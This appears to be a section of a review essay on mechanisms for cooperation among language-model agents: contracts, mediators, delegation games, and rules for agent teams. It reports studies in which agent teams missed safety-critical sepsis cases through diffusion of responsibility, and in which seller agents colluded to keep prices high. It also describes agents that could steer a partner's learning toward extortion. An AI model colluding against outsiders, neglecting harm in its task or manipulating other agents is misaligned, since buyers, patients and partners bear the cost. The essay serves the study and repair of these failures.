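Giving agents more information can also make a group worse off. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had populations of 50 GPT agents choose between two roads after receiving a routing tip. Adding one sentence warning that others might follow the tip raised the average travel time from 64 minutes to 95. The warning might have helped a single driver, but it pushed all the agents toward the same road and left the other nearly empty, although any agent on the crowded road could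 have saved 69 minutes by switching. In groups of 15 agents and five people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44.

### Contracts and mediators

Agents that cooperate conditionally give selfish partners a reason to cooperate, which is part of what a mechanism would otherwise have to do. Tit for tat does this, but it works only when agents meet repeatedly, and every defector can exploit it once. Contracts and mediators can make cooperation conditional even in a single encounter.

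Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, let one learning agent propose a contract that moves reward between agents depending on what they do. It takes effect only if all of them accept. In the usual prisoner's dilemma, suppose two agents agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator will pay the cooperator 3:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
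| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 3, 1 |
| **Row defects** | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

Under the contract, an agent gets 3 for cooperating, whatever the other does, and 1 or 2 for defecting. Two selfish agents would sign it, because each gets 3 with it and 2 without it.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove a general version of this. If all agents can see the state of the game and each other's actions, and contracts can depend on both, then agents that act rationally at every stage always reach the highest possible total reward. In Cleanup, for example, an agent that picks apples can offer to pay another for each square of river it cleans. This gives cleaners an income, which many of the benevolent agents trained without contracts never had.

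However, the agents may split the gains very unequally. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent that proposes the contract can demand a signing fee of almost 1. Its partner will still sign, because it would get only 2 without the contract, and the proposer ends up with nearly 4. The total is 6 whatever the fee. The theorem also assumes that nobody can break a contract, so it leaves out the cost of courts.

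A *mediator* is a third party that acts for any agent that chooses to delegate to it. Its plan is public. In the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperates on behalf of both agents if both have delegated, and defects on behalf of an agent that delegates alone:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects | Column delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| **Row defects** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
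| **Row delegates** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better if the other agent delegates too. The mediator works like a conditional cooperator that no other agent can exploit even once. Ivanov and colleagues trained mediators alongside selfish agents. When they trained a mediator only to maximise the agents' total payoff, some agents refused to delegate, either because its choices did not suit them or because they hoped to exploit the agents that did delegate. They also had to train the mediator to make delegating worthwhile for each agent.

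*CoopEval* compared several mechanisms using the same six models. The agents themselves proposed the contracts and the mediators' plans, then voted on which to use. In the reputation games, players changed partners every round and could see their new partner's record.

| | Average payoff | After users move to models that earn more |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners | 0.23 | – |
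| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | – |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediators | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column is strong evidence for designing better mechanisms. Competition for users almost eliminated cooperation without a mechanism but made it nearly universal with a good one. The models mostly gave self-interest as their reason for cooperating, so the cooperation did not depend on goodwill. However, these were small games with exact payoffs and perfect enforcement, and reputation did badly even though in theory it can work as well as the other mechanisms.

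Even a good mechanism does not fully protect a kind agent. The researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. It earned 0.56 on average, while one version of Gemini 3 Flash earned 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated.

### Loyalty to users and cooperation between agents

An AI agent can fail its own user, or it can serve that user well and still fail to work with other agents. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) call the first a problem of control and the second a problem of cooperation. In a *delegation game*, each person hands all decisions to their own agent, and the agents then interact.

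Their example has two self-driving cars that can each take a motorway or a beach road. The motorway is worth 6 to each passenger and the beach road 2, but if both cars choose the same road, each passenger loses 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. Suppose each car is loyal, meaning it values exactly what its passenger does. It then takes the motorway whatever the other car does, because it gets 3 instead of 2 if the other car takes the motorway, and 6 instead of 0 if the other takes the beach road. The passengers get 3 each, a total of 6, but would have got a total of 8 if the cars had taken different roads.

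Both cars are already perfectly loyal, so greater loyalty can't help, but concern for the other passenger can. With α above 1/3, a car that expects the other to take the motorway prefers the beach road, though the two still have to settle which of them goes there. A contract under which the passenger on the motorway pays 2 to the passenger on the beach road would also work, leaving both with 4.

Now suppose that one passenger wants the sea view and the other is in a hurry. The cars might divide the roads between them without trouble but still send each passenger down the wrong one, which would be a failure of control.

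Sourbut and colleagues split each problem further, into whether the preferences match and how competently the agents act on them. They prove that each of the four resulting measures can vary while the others stay fixed. Even when agents are perfectly loyal and competent and the game has only one equilibrium, users can lose almost all the available welfare. If the agents also work together perfectly, no user could gain without another losing, but total welfare may still be below its maximum if the agents give some users' interests more weight than others'.

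The distinction helps explain some of the language-model experiments. The copies of a model that locked each other out of a shared program were loyal to their users but did not cooperate with each other. Claudius, the shopkeeper, accommodated its customers at the expense of the business it worked for. Training both to be more accommodating to everyone might have ended the conflict between the copies sooner, but it would have made the shop lose more money.

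### The same models under different rules

Several recent experiments kept the language models fixed and changed their instructions, roles or tools. The most varied are in *Worse Together*, where Paliskara and colleagues tried to repair the teams that had done worse than a single coordinator. In one setting, researchers' agents shared a computing budget. With Claude Opus 5, teams achieved 30% of the best possible result and a coordinator achieved 64%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. As teams of Sonnet 5 agents grew from four to sixteen, the share that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

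Adding a team leader with no jobs of its own helped at every team size, even when the leader could only give advice. When leaders were told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator. The agents had apparently been willing to share, but none had taken responsibility for deciding whose work mattered most.

The same remedy did not work everywhere. The table shows how Claude teams did in three other settings:

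| Setting and rules | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Merging software changes before a deadline** (share of the best possible value) | | |
| No extra rules | 81% | 78% |
| Stated priorities and a leader who drops the last change | 97% | 97% |
| **Booking urgent patients into a full clinic** (share of patients handled successfully) | | |
| No extra rules | 70.5% | 65.3% |
| Instructions to book a visit that day, use information from relatives and finish before the call ends | 95.3% | 91.8% |
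| **Group orders and trips** (share of earlier failures put right) | | |
| Simply trying again | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a leader may place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No order until the agent has read its messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |

For software changes, the stated priorities accounted for most of the improvement. Given those priorities, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a leader as with one, and so did Sonnet 5 agents that were also told to drop the last change. For group orders, a leader made no difference because users' requests nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but often after it had ordered. Forcing that agent to read its messages first addressed this directly and helped more than rules against overriding other agents or ordering early.

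In the clinic, Opus 5 teams succeeded more often when their agents could not message each other (81.0%, against 69.5% with messages), though they still shared patients' notes. The clinic's instructions can be seen as both a mechanism and a change to the agents, because they are rules that work by changing how each agent behaves. The coordinator seems to have worked without these instructions, so the instructed teams' better results don't show that teams are better than a coordinator.

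In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) reused the sepsis and news tasks on which Shen and colleagues had found teams less careful than single agents. Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In the sepsis task, teams caught fewer cases than a single agent did, by about 5 percentage points with Opus 4.1, 35 with Opus 4.6 and 59 with the more capable Mythos Preview. In the news task, however, the gap between teams and single agents was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points. Using a better model therefore does not reliably fix a badly organised team.

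Having programmers review each other's work did not reliably close the gap in the sepsis task, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety. A group chat helped somewhat, but only with two of the models. Making one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code, worked much better, and it worked best when the manager also wrote a document setting out what safety required. On average, the share of cases caught was about 26 points higher for teams with a lead than for ordinary teams, 15 points higher for teams with only the document, and 32 points higher for teams with both. For single agents, it was 24 points higher.

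Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole system, notice harm or try to fix it, and these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The researchers did not assign the behaviours at random, so the result suggests but does not prove that they caused the gap. The same behaviours explained the gap much less well in the news task.

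The task required a tradeoff between safety and cost, so catching more cases meant spending more. A system that met the cost target could treat at most 14 of the 100 patients, although 28 had sepsis. With a lead, teams spent more and missed fewer cases, as a single agent would have. This happened only because the model in that role acted to protect patients once the job was clearly its own. All of these models were versions of Claude.

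A rule can also help by making identical agents behave differently. In the server experiment with nine agents and room for eight jobs, Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a number. With the Sol model, groups completed an average of 6.0 jobs without numbers, 5.1 when all nine agents received the same number, and 7.25 when each received a different one. Gemini groups also improved, from 5.0 to 7.25. The rule didn't help Haiku agents, which all chose server A regardless.

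Groups can also write their own rules. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, simulated agents harvesting from a shared resource that grows back, such as a fish stock. In each round, language-model agents proposed norms in ordinary words and voted on them, then decided whether to give up some of their own payoff to punish others. When the researchers first tested the design with simple programs, cooperation faded after they switched off punishment. The language-model groups all used the same voting procedure, but how well they sustained cooperation differed systematically between models.

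### Rules that serve coercion

A mechanism strong enough to enforce cooperation can also enforce other behaviour. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson made this point in the title of their 1992 paper, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. Suppose every household in a village must spend £100 a year on a ceremony that nobody enjoys. The neighbours impose a £500 fine on anyone who refuses, and they also fine anyone who won't help collect it. No household gains by refusing alone, so the ceremony continues. Altruists who can't bring themselves to punish would weaken this rule, just as they weaken useful ones.

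An agent that can bind itself to a promise can usually also bind itself to a threat. Influence over how others learn can likewise help or harm a partner. Ivanov and colleagues describe LOLA, a method by which an agent steers its partner's learning towards cooperation. An agent with that skill might also teach its partner to accept a smaller share, much as extortioners do in the evolutionary models.

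Huang, Truong and colleagues argue in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* for designing institutions for groups of agents, but they note that coercive regimes have used the same methods. They also argue that people should have a say in which values these institutions embody, for as long as people bear the consequences.

### Which failures each approach can repair

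| Failure | Change in the agents | Change in the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Altruists get stuck in the worse of two equilibria | Reason as a team | Let them talk, or appoint a coordinator |
| Selfish drivers fill the space that altruists leave | Anticipate how others will respond | Open the closed road, or charge a toll that everyone feels |
| Kind members tolerate low contributions | Combine kindness with reciprocity | Use penalties that don't depend on anyone's anger |
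| Others exploit an unconditional cooperator | Cooperate conditionally | Use contracts or mediators |
| Someone saves too little because a relative will help | Learn to refuse, which is hard for an altruist | Require saving or a fixed transfer |
| Good conduct makes a rule seem unnecessary | Support the rule as well as behaving well | Tie the rule to the harm that remains |
| Identical agents crowd the same option | Choose at random in suitable proportions | Give each agent a different number |
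| Nobody checks the team's work as a whole | Look beyond the assigned task | Give one agent the responsibility and the authority |
| Members cooperate at outsiders' expense | Care about outsiders too | Limit what members may agree to |

The changes in the middle column often work only if enough agents make them. One driver who anticipates the traffic barely affects the average, and a team reasoner needs others who reason the same way. The changes in the right-hand column can reach everyone at once, but somebody must first identify the cause of the failure and have the power to change the rules. Identifying the cause matters because a change that fixes one failure may not fix another, as when a leader rescued the shared computing budget but didn't help with the group orders.

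In the last row, a mechanism that helps the members cooperate makes matters worse. The sellers in Anthropic's market had to trust each other to keep prices high. With an enforceable contract they would not have needed trust, and *CoopEval* warns that its mechanisms could support this kind of collusion. A mediator like the one Ivanov and colleagues trained, which maximises the total reward of the agents that delegate to it, would have raised prices for the sellers. To protect buyers, the mediator would have to count their losses too, or a regulator would have to forbid it from setting prices.
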